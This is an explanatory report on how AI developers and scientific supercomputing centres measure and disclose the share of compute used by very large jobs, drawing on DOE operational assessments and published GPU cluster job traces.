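# Measuring and disclosing how AI developers divide computing power between very large training runs and other jobs

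## What is being measured, and why does it matter?

Companies that develop large AI models use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or in-house designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer's fleet is all the AI chips it can use, owned or rented, across every site. A few very large training runs occupy part of the fleet for weeks at a time. The other chips run thousands of smaller experiments, produce training data, test models and answer customers' requests. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power each of these uses. By contrast, publicly funded supercomputing centres, including those of the US Department of Energy, have long published the share of their machines' time used by jobs above a set size.

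Even deciding which chips to count as part of a developer's fleet takes some care. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates developers' computing power, counts the chips a developer uses, regardless of who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Google owns far more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use, because it rents some to outside firms, including Anthropic, and needs others for its own products.

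### Clusters, schedulers and jobs

A cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node in an AI cluster holds several AI chips. A job is one piece of work with a request for a certain number of nodes or chips. Researchers normally submit jobs to a program called the scheduler, which sets where and when each one runs.

Slurm is a widely used scheduler. According to SchedMD, the company behind it, Slurm's main functions are to give users access to nodes for a period of time, start and monitor work on them, and manage the queue when users want more than the cluster has. Administrators can set up several queues with different limits on the size and length of jobs. An optional database records each job, and any statistic about job sizes is calculated from records like these.

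Large training jobs are hard to schedule. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) explains that on Google's TPUs, a training job cannot start until all the chips it requests are free at the same time and connected in the right pattern. The scheduler may have to evict other jobs to make room. Training programs therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they can resume after an eviction or a hardware failure.

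One training run can consist of many jobs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a stage of training that lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and needed 103 recoveries after interruptions. Reflection used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. A log of such a run could contain one entry or more than a hundred, depending on how the scheduler records restarts, so anyone measuring the run's size has to combine the right entries.

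Large runs also share their hardware with other jobs. Reflection's scheduler ranks all jobs by strict priority and moves or stops lower-ranked ones when a higher-ranked job needs their nodes. The main job gets 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack, and the other two are spares that run low-priority jobs until they are needed.

### What the chips are used for

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Many developers follow this with a mid-training stage on more selective data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the developer releases the resulting model, these stages together make up the final training run.

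Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training a model from running it (inference). Reflection's main reinforcement-learning campaign ran for about four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran it to produce attempts at tasks. Most of the GPUs were therefore doing inference, but their work still counts as part of the final training run.

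Much work comes before and around that run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of which ideas work, and the training of models the developer never releases. Synthetic data is training material that an existing model writes, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which covers the computing behind the speech model Moshi, divides the research itself more finely, into debugging, design and tuning (including directions the team later dropped), ablations, and final training. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a model to measure its contribution.

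Evaluation, the testing of models, can be part of a training run or a separate job. Moshi's developers ran some tests during training runs, and their accounts distinguish the phases within a run from the purposes of the research. A developer that counts only separate evaluation jobs will report less evaluation than one that also counts tests run during training.

Once a model is trained, developers use compute to run it (inference), both for customers and for their own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that models used inside a developer typically work as agents in research and engineering, carrying out long tasks instead of answering single questions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list internal inference as a separate category from pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation and external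 deployment. R&D compute covers all of these except external deployment. Internal inference counts only when it supports research, and uses such as a chatbot for the company's sales department are harder to classify.

### FLOP, chip-hours and money

The most direct measure of computing work is the number of arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a measure of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed.

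Analysts can estimate a training run's FLOP from the number of training tokens and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, and it was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 23.4 billion by 23.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

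A chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour. Reflection's 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days come to about 3.2 million chip-hours. Schedulers routinely record chip-hours, but a new chip can do far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore converts the chips in mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, so one TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

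Companies record their computing in money. The cost of rented chips is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price, which Denain and Wu assume is $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Prices vary with the contract and the type of chip, so two developers with equal bills may have bought quite different amounts of computing.

### Reserved chips and busy chips

A chip reserved for a job may be idle. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a public page about the university's GPU cluster, warns that its figures describe hours "allocated by the scheduler". The scheduler, Slurm, records that a job had a GPU but not whether the GPU was busy. For the year to date, the page reports that jobs held 77.7% of available GPU-hours, or 73.5% of all installed GPU-hours, which include those of machines that were down or in maintenance.

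A chip's standard activity reading can overstate how much of the chip is in use. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. An Nvidia A100 contains 108 processing units, so a program that keeps only one of them continuously busy produces a reading of 100%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study of a cluster of A100s, found that the reading often misrepresents real use for this reason.

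Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is a stricter measure. It is the number of useful operations a run performs divided by the maximum its chips could have performed in the same time. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the 1,000 chips could perform 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If training the model required 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the MFU was 40%.

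The same relation turns hardware records into FLOP. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the version in the European Union's guidelines for AI developers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation.

The training run's share of computing power can depend on the unit used. The 30-day run above used 720,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.44 million at $2 an hour. If the developer used another 720,000 chip-hours for experiments at an MFU of 20%, the training run would account for half of the chip-hours and half of the money, but two-thirds of the FLOP. Denain and Wu expect real developers' experiments to have a lower MFU than their carefully prepared final runs, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs.

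Low MFU is not always a sign of waste. Some work, including much inference, spends its time moving data between memory and processor. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the standard utilisation reading can then stay high while MFU falls. MFU also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the run in the example would have an MFU of only 20% if measured against the 8-bit peak.

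The numerator can also be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Nvidia on 288 GPUs for which the training software reported an MFU of about 54%, while counters on the chips put it near 26%. The software's formula for counting operations did not fit the model's unusual architecture.

MFU covers only the time when a run is executing. Wongpanich and colleagues calculate a fleet's efficiency by multiplying three factors: the share of the fleet's chip-time in which jobs hold all the chips they need, the share of that time in which they make progress that is saved in a checkpoint, and how close the program then comes to its ideal speed. In Beam's pretraining, for example, steps that counted towards the finished model filled 77% of the 21.9 days, and MFU averaged 18% while the run was executing. Multiplying the two figures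 implies that the reserved chips delivered about 14% of their theoretical maximum.

### Three questions about the division

People who ask how a developer divides its compute may be asking about any of three splits. The first is between jobs that use more than some number of chips and smaller jobs. The second is between R&D and serving customers. The third is within R&D, between the final training runs of released models and everything else.

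A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A developer uses 20 million chip-hours in one quarter and counts a job as large if it runs on at least 1,000 chips.

| Work | Chips per job | Chip-hours | Large job? | R&D? | Final run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model that it releases | 6,000 | 3 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model that it abandons | 6,000 | 3 million | Yes | Yes | No |
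| Generating synthetic data | 2,000 | 1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experiments and evaluations | Under 500 | 5 million | No | Yes | No |
| Serving customers | Under 100 | 8 million | No | No | No |

R&D takes 60% of the fleet's chip-hours. Large jobs take 58% of the R&D chip-hours, but the final run takes only 25%. The abandoned model accounts for most of the gap. Its training job used the same number of chips for the same number of weeks as the job that produced the released model, so the two look the same in scheduler records. Managers decided to abandon the model only after its training job had run.

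The large-job share also depends on how it is defined. It drops from 58% to 35% if the denominator includes computing power used to serve customers. If the developer raises the threshold for a large job to 4,000 chips, the data-generation jobs no longer count and the share of R&D computing power becomes 50%. Counting only large jobs can also leave out part of the final training run, such as a last round of fine-tuning on 200 chips.

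### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to know how developers divide their computing power in order to estimate the size of the largest models from the total supply. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, for example, had to assume that training released models would take 40% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after that, and also how much of this the largest model would get. The division matters to regulators because their thresholds apply to single models. The EU places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the same model. A developer's unrelated experiments do not count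 towards that total, however much compute they use altogether. The cost of the final training run is only the minimum a model could have cost to develop, and the company accounts published so far suggest that it is the smaller part of R&D spending. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns this from the leader could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

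## How do scientific supercomputing centres report the share used by large jobs?

The US Department of Energy pays for some of the world's largest supercomputers and gives scientists time on them, mostly through competitions. Two of its centres, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in Illinois, exist mainly to run calculations that are too big for other machines. Every year each centre publishes an assessment of its operations that includes the percentage of node-hours that went to large jobs. The department calls these capability jobs, where "capability" refers only to how much of the machine a job occupies, not to what an AI model can do.

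### The Oak Ridge rule

At Oak Ridge, a capability job is one that uses at least 20% of a machine's available nodes. Under the targets in *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), these jobs must account for at least 30% of all node-hours consumed in a machine's first year and at least 35% in later years.

Frontier, the centre's largest machine, had 9,408 nodes in 2023, so a capability job needed at least 1,882 of them, or about 7,500 GPUs. A ten-hour job on 1,882 nodes added 18,820 node-hours to both the numerator and the denominator of the large-job share, while a job on 1,881 nodes added only to the denominator.

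The assessment also covers availability, the share of time the machine was working, and utilisation, the share of the working machine that had jobs on it.

| Measure | Formula (× 100) | Frontier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled availability | (time in period − all outages) ÷ (time in period − scheduled outages) | 99.81% |
| Overall availability | (time in period − all outages) ÷ time in period | 98.49% |
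| Utilisation | node-hours used ÷ node-hours available | 86.66% |
| Large-job share | node-hours of jobs on at least 20% of available nodes ÷ node-hours of all jobs | 57.55% |

The denominator of the large-job share excludes idle nodes and outages. A machine that ran one large job in January and sat idle for the rest of the year would have a large-job share of 100%. To find how much of the machine's total capacity went to large jobs, a reader has to multiply the share by utilisation and overall availability. For Frontier in 2024, the result is about 49%.

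### Results for Frontier and Summit

Frontier entered full production in April 2023. Summit, its predecessor, closed in November 2024. The table below also gives the large-job share within the two programmes that award most of the computing time: INCITE, a competition for large scientific projects, and ALCC, which the department's computing office manages. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024).

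| Machine and year | Target | All projects | INCITE | ALCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2022 | 35% | 56.51% | 57.38% | 53.25% |
| Summit, 2023 | 35% | 45.63% | 53.86% | 26.51% |
| Summit, 2024 | None | 36.94% | No awards | 74.02% |
| Frontier, 2023 | 30% | 79.08% | 77.87% | 90.50% |
| Frontier, 2024 | 35% | 57.55% | 56.18% | 53.57% |

The 2024 assessment lists Summit's share for 2023 as 56.51%. That is the 2022 figure, which someone appears to have carried over by mistake.

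Oak Ridge exceeded its minimum target for large jobs every time it had one. Even in 2024, more than a third of the node-hours used by large jobs on Frontier could have gone to smaller jobs instead, and the centre would still have met the target.

Frontier's large-job share nevertheless fell by more than 21 percentage points in a year. Abraham and colleagues give no reason, but their figures rule out a change in who was using the machine as the explanation. INCITE's portion of Frontier's time rose from 46% to 62%, ALCC's fell from 38% to 28%, and the Exascale Computing Project, a software programme that had taken 15% in 2023, no longer had a portion of its own. If every programme had kept its large-job share from 2023, the new mix would have produced an overall figure of about 79%. The large-job share fell within the programmes, most steeply in ALCC.

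It is also unlikely that small jobs filled nodes that had stood idle the year before, because utilisation hardly changed (86.33% in 2023 and 86.66% in 2024). The 2023 figures start in April, so the two years should be compared per day. If the published shares apply to all the node-hours used, large jobs used about a quarter fewer node-hours per day in 2024 than in 2023 and smaller jobs used more than twice as many, so smaller jobs displaced large ones.

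One possible reason for the fall is that a new machine first attracts teams that have spent years preparing to run on all of it, and a wider group follows, but this is a guess. The newest assessment in *Center Reports*, OLCF's public list, is for 2024, so the series does not show whether the fall continued after that.

The last drop in Summit's large-job share is easier to explain. Oak Ridge had planned to retire the machine after 2023, so neither INCITE nor ALCC offered new time on it for 2024. (ALCC's 74.02% that year comes from leftover work that made up about 1% of the hours.) The centre then kept Summit running under a one-year programme called SummitPLUS, which gave 108 projects an average of 175,000 node-hours each. The smallest capability job on Summit used 922 nodes, or about 22,000 node-hours a day. An average award would cover only about eight days of such a job, and the smallest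 awards would cover less than one.

### Other definitions

Argonne also sets its threshold at 20%, but excludes some nodes from the count. According to ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*, the centre excludes 64 of the 560 nodes on its Polaris machine: 56 reserved for urgent work from scientific instruments and 8 for debugging. The threshold is therefore 20% of 496 nodes, or 99 nodes, instead of the 112 it would be if every node counted.

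Argonne's target, which is lower than Oak Ridge's and covers only INCITE projects, is for large jobs to use at least 20% of INCITE node-hours. They used 56.7% in 2023 and 61.4% in 2024. Across all projects, large jobs used 52.6% of node-hours in 2023 and 55.0% in 2024. Argonne also publishes the share of node-hours used by jobs that run on at least 60% of the nodes. In 2024 these jobs used only 11.3% of INCITE node-hours, so most of the large-job time on Polaris went to jobs that left more than 40% of the nodes free for others.

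The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, another Department of Energy centre, used a fixed number of nodes to define large jobs on its machine Cori. *NERSC Operational Metrics Report* (Leak, 2020) defines the measure as the percentage of hours that went to jobs on 1,024 nodes or more, and reports that this share was above target.

A much stricter policy applied to Red Storm, a machine that Sandia National Laboratories was preparing in 2005 for itself and two other nuclear weapons laboratories. *Red Storm Capability Computing Queuing Policy* (Ang, Ballance and colleagues, 2005) describes a requirement that 80% of node-hours go to jobs using at least 40% of the system. The formula, like Oak Ridge's, divides the node-hours used by large jobs by those used by large and small jobs combined. Ang and colleagues planned to exclude interactive work, which did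 not pass through the scheduler, and node-hours lost to machine faults.

The size of "the system" could change on Red Storm. Staff could throw switches that divided its 10,368 compute nodes into a classified and an unclassified section, and the 40% threshold applied to each section separately. A job needed 4,147 nodes to count as large when the machine was whole, but only 1,075 in a section of 2,688. The same 2,000-node job could therefore count as large or small depending on how the machine was divided that week.

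### Averages instead of thresholds

Centres can describe job sizes without choosing a threshold, for example by reporting the average size, but small jobs are so numerous that they dominate the average. *Analyzing Resource Utilization in an HPC System* (Li, Michelogiannakis and colleagues, 2023) covers a month of jobs on Perlmutter, NERSC's successor to Cori. Among GPU jobs that lasted at least an hour, 66% used a single node and only 0.3% used more than 128.

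Analysts can deal with this by weighting each job by the computing time it consumed:

Usage-weighted average size = sum of (job size × job usage) ÷ sum of job usage

Suppose a machine runs 99 jobs on one node each and one job on 1,000 nodes, all for an hour. The plain average job size is 11 nodes, but the average weighted by node-hours is 910, which better describes where the node-hours went.

*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) gives both averages for XSEDE, a programme that gave US researchers access to supercomputers at several universities. Between 2011 and 2017 the plain average stayed fairly steady, but the weighted average fell from almost 10,000 processor cores to about 1,000 because very large jobs became much rarer.

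Simakov and colleagues give several reasons for the decline. XSEDE's machine Kraken, which had run many of the largest jobs, closed in 2014. A separate machine, Blue Waters, was available for work of that size. Processor cores had also become faster, so a calculation needed fewer of them. When the analysts converted all cores into equivalents of Kraken's, the decline was less steep. A fixed threshold in nodes or cores has the same weakness, because it represents more computing power with each generation of hardware.

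Limits on job size also contributed. Stampede, another XSEDE machine, had 102,400 cores, but by default a job could use at most 16,384 of them (16%). Under the Oak Ridge definition, its large-job share would have been zero unless staff granted exceptions, even if users wanted to run bigger jobs.

In the same analysis, Simakov and colleagues also measure usage by project depth, which they define as the number of cores in a project's largest job. They reason that smaller jobs often prepare for the largest one or process its results. They found that the 27% of projects with a depth above 1,023 cores accounted for 73% of all usage. This measure includes the work that supports a large job, but it also counts a whole year of small jobs as deep if the project ran a single large one.

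### One comparison, two rankings

Two machines ranked by the share of computing used by large jobs can swap places depending on whether "large" means a percentage of a machine's nodes, such as 20%, or a fixed number, such as 1,024. This happened with Frontier and Polaris in the 2024 INCITE results. Both machines have four GPUs per node, although the GPUs are of different makes.

| | Frontier | Polaris |
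|---|---|---|
| Nodes counted | Over 9,400 | 496 |
| Smallest job above the 20% threshold | About 1,900 nodes | 99 nodes |
| INCITE share, jobs on at least 20% of nodes | 56.18% | 61.4% |
| INCITE share, jobs on at least 1,024 nodes | At least 56.18% | 0% |

Large jobs account for a higher share of use on Polaris than on Frontier under Oak Ridge's definition. Under the 1,024-node threshold NERSC used for Cori, Polaris's share is zero because it has fewer than 1,024 nodes. Frontier's share is at least 56.18%, because every job above its 20% threshold also uses well over 1,024 nodes, and jobs between the two thresholds would raise the figure.

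The relative threshold suits a manager who wants to know whether a machine is doing work that a much smaller one could not. It is a poor measure of the size of the calculations, because a capability job on Polaris can use fewer than 400 GPUs, about a twentieth of the minimum on Frontier. Anyone who wants to measure size needs an absolute threshold and has to revise it as hardware improves.

### Why the centres can produce the figure

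The centres' records are unusually simple. Each machine has its own scheduler, and Oak Ridge records the node-hours each job uses and totals them by user, project and programme.

Supercomputing centres also commonly assign whole nodes so that jobs do not interfere with one another, as Li and colleagues explain. On Perlmutter, a user who asks for one GPU receives all four in the node, and the other three may sit idle. Because these jobs do not share nodes, their node-hours add up to the total without double counting. Centres that let jobs share nodes, as some XSEDE centres did, have to count in cores or chips.

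Most importantly, the Department of Energy asks its centres for this figure. It puts the same questions to them each year, including whether operations met their targets and whether the centre divided its time among the programmes as agreed. A centre that changed its definition of a large job halfway through a machine's life would have to explain the change to its funders. AI developers have no such reviewer, which is one of several difficulties in applying the rule to them.

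### How centres steer the result

A centre can do a great deal to bring its share up to the target. Oak Ridge assigns staff scientists to help users adapt their programs to more nodes, and it gives large jobs priority in the queue. The scheduler ranks jobs mainly by how long they have waited, and it treats a large job as though it had already waited for days. A presentation by ORNL, the national laboratory that houses the centre, gives the rules for Summit:

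| Nodes requested | Longest permitted run | Head start in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 2,765–4,608 | 24 hours | 15 days |
| 922–2,764 | 24 hours | 10 days |
| 92–921 | 12 hours | None |
| 46–91 | 6 hours | None |
| 1–45 | 2 hours | None |

The second row begins at 922 nodes because that is 20% of the machine's 4,608 nodes. A user whose program ran well on 800 nodes had a strong reason to ask for 922, because the job would then be queued as if it had already waited ten days and could run for twice as long.

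Frontier's rules are similar. ORNL's scheduling code gives jobs on at least 1,882 nodes (20% of the machine) a head start of four days in the queue, and jobs on at least 5,645 nodes (60%) a head start of eight days. Jobs from projects that won time through the national INCITE or ALCC competitions normally get only one day over other projects.

Favouring large jobs in the queue is an old practice. An archived *Scheduling Policy* for Jaguar, Oak Ridge's main machine in 2008, gives jobs on more than 6,000 processors an eight-day head start. Argonne also encourages large jobs by letting INCITE and ALCC projects that have used up their allocated time continue to 125% of it if they run capability-sized jobs.

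NERSC, by contrast, aims to get as much work through the machine as possible while keeping utilisation high, according to its user guide, *Job Scheduling*. The same scientists running the same programs would probably produce a lower large-job share there than at Oak Ridge. A published share therefore depends partly on the centre's own rules and is not a reliable measure of how much large-scale computing scientists need.

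### Does the measure reward size instead of science?

The large-job share can rise without any benefit to science. Before Red Storm opened, Ang and colleagues expected users waiting in the queue to look for ways around the policy. They noted that a user could request more nodes than a problem needed, spread a program over so many nodes that it ran inefficiently, or bundle ten or a hundred small jobs into one that qualified as large. Sandia planned to treat requests for unneeded nodes as a very serious offence, but it is hard to tell a bundle from a real large job using a scheduler's records.

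The measure also conflicts with the aim of keeping a machine busy. While a large job waits for enough nodes to become free, the scheduler can fill the gaps with short jobs that will finish in time, which is called backfill. Suppose that out of every 100 available node-hours, large jobs use 70, small jobs use 10 and 20 go unused. Large jobs then account for 87.5% of the node-hours used. If backfill uses 15 of the idle node-hours, utilisation rises from 80% to 95%, but the large-job share drops to 74%. Ang and colleagues considered subtracting backfill jobs from the denominator, which would stop backfill from lowering the share but would require the scheduler to label those jobs.

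The case for the policy is that some problems have no useful answer at a smaller scale, such as a simulation that needs three dimensions instead of two, or a much finer grid. Small jobs can run on cheaper computers. Ang and colleagues argue that after paying for a machine that performs well at full scale, the laboratories should not waste it on work that does not need it. The laboratories had recently run two machines, ASCI White and ASCI Q, without such a rule. They divided the nodes among themselves, with half for the host and a quarter for each of the other two, and jobs that needed most of a machine became hard to run.

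That is a good argument for reserving a substantial part of a large machine for jobs that need it. It does not show that a larger share is always better, or that Frontier served science better at 79% than at 58%. Besides the share, the centres' assessments list publications and describe scientific results. A minimum of 35%, well below what Oak Ridge usually achieves, leaves plenty of room for other work. The queue rules are harder to defend on these grounds, because they give every large job a head start, whether or not the science requires a job that size.

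### Large jobs and busy chips

The share counts the nodes that a job reserves and doesn't measure how heavily the job uses them. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied this use on Perlmutter by matching the scheduler's records for March 2025 with GPU readings taken every ten seconds. They excluded staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used their GPUs. Of the remaining 75,703 jobs, 85% ran on a single node.

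GPU utilisation, the standard measure of how active the chips are, was highest in mid-sized jobs, averaging 47–48% in those on 33 to 512 GPUs. Among jobs on more than 512 GPUs, the median was about 20%. Cankur and colleagues think utilisation was probably lower in the largest jobs because GPUs can spend more time waiting to exchange data and synchronise when a job uses more of them.

The size of the drop is uncertain because 47–48% is a mean and 20% is a median. The top group also includes jobs that are not capability jobs in Oak Ridge's sense. On Perlmutter, 512 GPUs is about 7% of the machine's 7,168, and a job would need more than 1,400 to reach Oak Ridge's 20% threshold. A job with a low reading can still be a good use of the machine if the problem could not run on fewer chips.

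Still, the effect on the large-job share could be considerable. If large jobs take half of a machine's node-hours and keep their GPUs busy 20% of the time, while other jobs keep theirs busy 47% of the time, then large jobs account for 30% of the time GPUs spend running something. Denain and Wu expect the opposite pattern at AI developers, so the correction there may raise the large-job share.

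## What do the job logs of AI clusters show?

AI developers rarely report a large-job share like the one Oak Ridge publishes. But engineers at several companies have analysed the scheduler records of individual clusters, usually to improve scheduling or cope with hardware failures. Some have also released the records, which researchers call traces.

### From a log to a distribution

A trace has one row per job. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre Acme, each row gives the job's submission, start and end times; the GPUs, processors and memory it requested; its working directory; and its final status (completed, failed or cancelled). A separate monitoring system samples hardware activity every 15 seconds.

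To calculate a distribution, the analyst groups the jobs by size, adds up each group's GPU-hours (its GPU time) and divides by the total. An invented log of 100 jobs shows how far the share of jobs can differ from the share of GPU time:

| Jobs | GPUs per job | Running time | GPU-hours | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 10 minutes | 15 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 8 | 2 hours | 144 | 9% | 2.7% |
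| 1 | 512 | 10 hours | 5,120 | 1% | 97.0% |

Most studies plot the distribution of GPU time by job size as a cumulative curve, which shows the percentage used by jobs up to each size. The large-job share is 100% minus the curve's value at the chosen size threshold.

Time limits, like restarts, can make one training run appear in the log as several jobs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describe two clusters at Meta where no job can last more than seven days, so a four-week run needs at least four jobs. This raises the number of large jobs but doesn't change their share of GPU time, as long as each part uses enough chips to pass the threshold. Splitting work into many small jobs that run at the same time is a bigger problem, because all of them may fall below the threshold.

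### Clusters before large language models

The earliest well-known trace comes from Philly, a Microsoft service on which product groups trained models for tasks such as image classification and speech recognition. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) studied 96,260 jobs from 75 days in late 2017. The cluster had 2,490 GPUs, but the average job requested fewer than two and the largest requested 128. They grouped all jobs on more than eight GPUs into a single size class. They note that larger jobs ran longer and therefore made up most of the demand, but give no percentage.

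SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released job logs from its Helios data centre for April to September 2020. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed four Helios clusters with 6,416 GPUs in total. More than half of the GPU jobs in each cluster used a single GPU, but these jobs took only 3–12% of GPU time. Jobs on eight or more GPUs made up less than 10% of GPU jobs but about 60% of GPU time.

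SenseTime's rules limited the size of jobs. The company divided each cluster among its research and product groups, and no group could exceed its allotment. In May 2020, the largest allotment in the Earth cluster was 208 GPUs, so no group could run a 256-GPU job there, although the cluster had more than 1,100 GPUs.

The trace from PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform, appears to show the opposite pattern. It covers 6,742 GPUs in July and August 2020, and according to the Shanghai study, single-GPU jobs took over 68% of GPU time. PAI ran both training and inference, which often needs few chips per job, but the figure probably still exaggerates the role of small jobs. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explains that a PAI job consists of tasks, each of which runs as one or more instances. For example, a distributed training job might have ten workers that request one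 GPU each. The paper reports that most jobs request several GPUs, and that tasks whose instances must start together account for 79% of GPU demand. This is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai study's average of 0.7 GPUs per PAI job, unless that study used each worker's request as the size of a job.

### Clusters for large language models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory collected its trace from March to August 2023, when Acme's two language-model clusters, Seren and Kalos, had 2,288 and 2,416 Nvidia A100s. On Kalos, jobs on at least 256 GPUs used over 96% of GPU time. Single-GPU jobs used less than 2% on each cluster, though they were the majority of jobs.

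The laboratory also sorted the jobs by purpose. Pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs on Kalos and 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs and 0.8% of the time. On Seren, which also ran fine-tuning and experiments with models that handle images, pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time.

Part of this concentration was a choice, because the laboratory's scheduler reserved most of the GPUs for pretraining and left evaluation jobs to compete for the few that remained. As a result, evaluation jobs waited longest in the queue, although they were the smallest and shortest. Like Oak Ridge's priority rules, the reservation increased the large-job share.

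Meta's two research clusters served a wider range of work. RSC-1, with about 16,000 A100 GPUs, was a general cluster that had trained some of Meta's earlier language models, and RSC-2, with about 8,000, was mainly for computer vision. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of records ending in 2024, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on at least 256 GPUs used more than 66% of GPU time on RSC-1 and more than 52% on RSC-2. Over 90% of jobs used less than one eight-GPU server, and they accounted for less than 10% of GPU time. The largest jobs, on about 4,000 GPUs, were under 1% of jobs and used 12% of GPU time.

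SAKURAONE is a much smaller system, with 100 nodes and 800 H100s, run by the Japanese company SAKURA internet. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a single project used it to adapt two language models of about 70 billion parameters to medical text. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, found that jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of GPU time. Single-node jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs and used 1.8% of GPU time.

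The mix of job sizes changed during the project. Users kept submitting jobs on 17 to 32 nodes from mid-January to early March, while they continued pretraining the models. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 nodes became more common, probably because fine-tuning had begun. A log from January alone would therefore show a different division from a log of the whole project.

Few newer traces give a distribution by size. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, covers one week on one cluster at a large organisation. Users submitted over 28,000 jobs, requesting more than 700,000 GPUs in total. That is about 25 GPUs per job, compared with 6.3 in Acme, but this average does not show how much time the large jobs took. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a private trace of 500 language-model training jobs from a 1,024-GPU cluster,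 but its public data still includes Philly, Helios and Acme.

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest trace so far. It covers six months of 2025 on ASI, Alibaba's shared internal infrastructure, with 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs from 81 departments. The largest generative-AI job used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once, or just over 1% of all the GPUs. It used over 800,000 GPU-hours in total, roughly 0.1% of what the whole system could have supplied in six months.

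### The results side by side

The fourth column of the table shows job size divided by cluster size, the same measure the Department of Energy's centres use. The Helios figures are based on the sizes of the individual clusters.

| Cluster and period | GPUs | Jobs counted | Job size as share of cluster | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly, Oct–Dec 2017 | 2,490 | "Larger" jobs, up to 128 GPUs | Up to 5% | Most |
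| Helios, Apr–Sep 2020 | 1,064–2,112 per cluster | 1 GPU | Under 0.1% | 3–12% |
| Helios, Apr–Sep 2020 | 1,064–2,112 per cluster | 8 GPUs or more | From 0.4–0.8% | About 60% |
| PAI, Jul–Aug 2020 | 6,742 | 1 GPU | 0.01% | Over 68% (probably too high) |
| Acme, Seren, Mar–Aug 2023 | 2,288 | 1 GPU | 0.04% | Under 2% |
| Acme, Kalos, Mar–Aug 2023 | 2,416 | 256 GPUs or more | From 11% | Over 96% |
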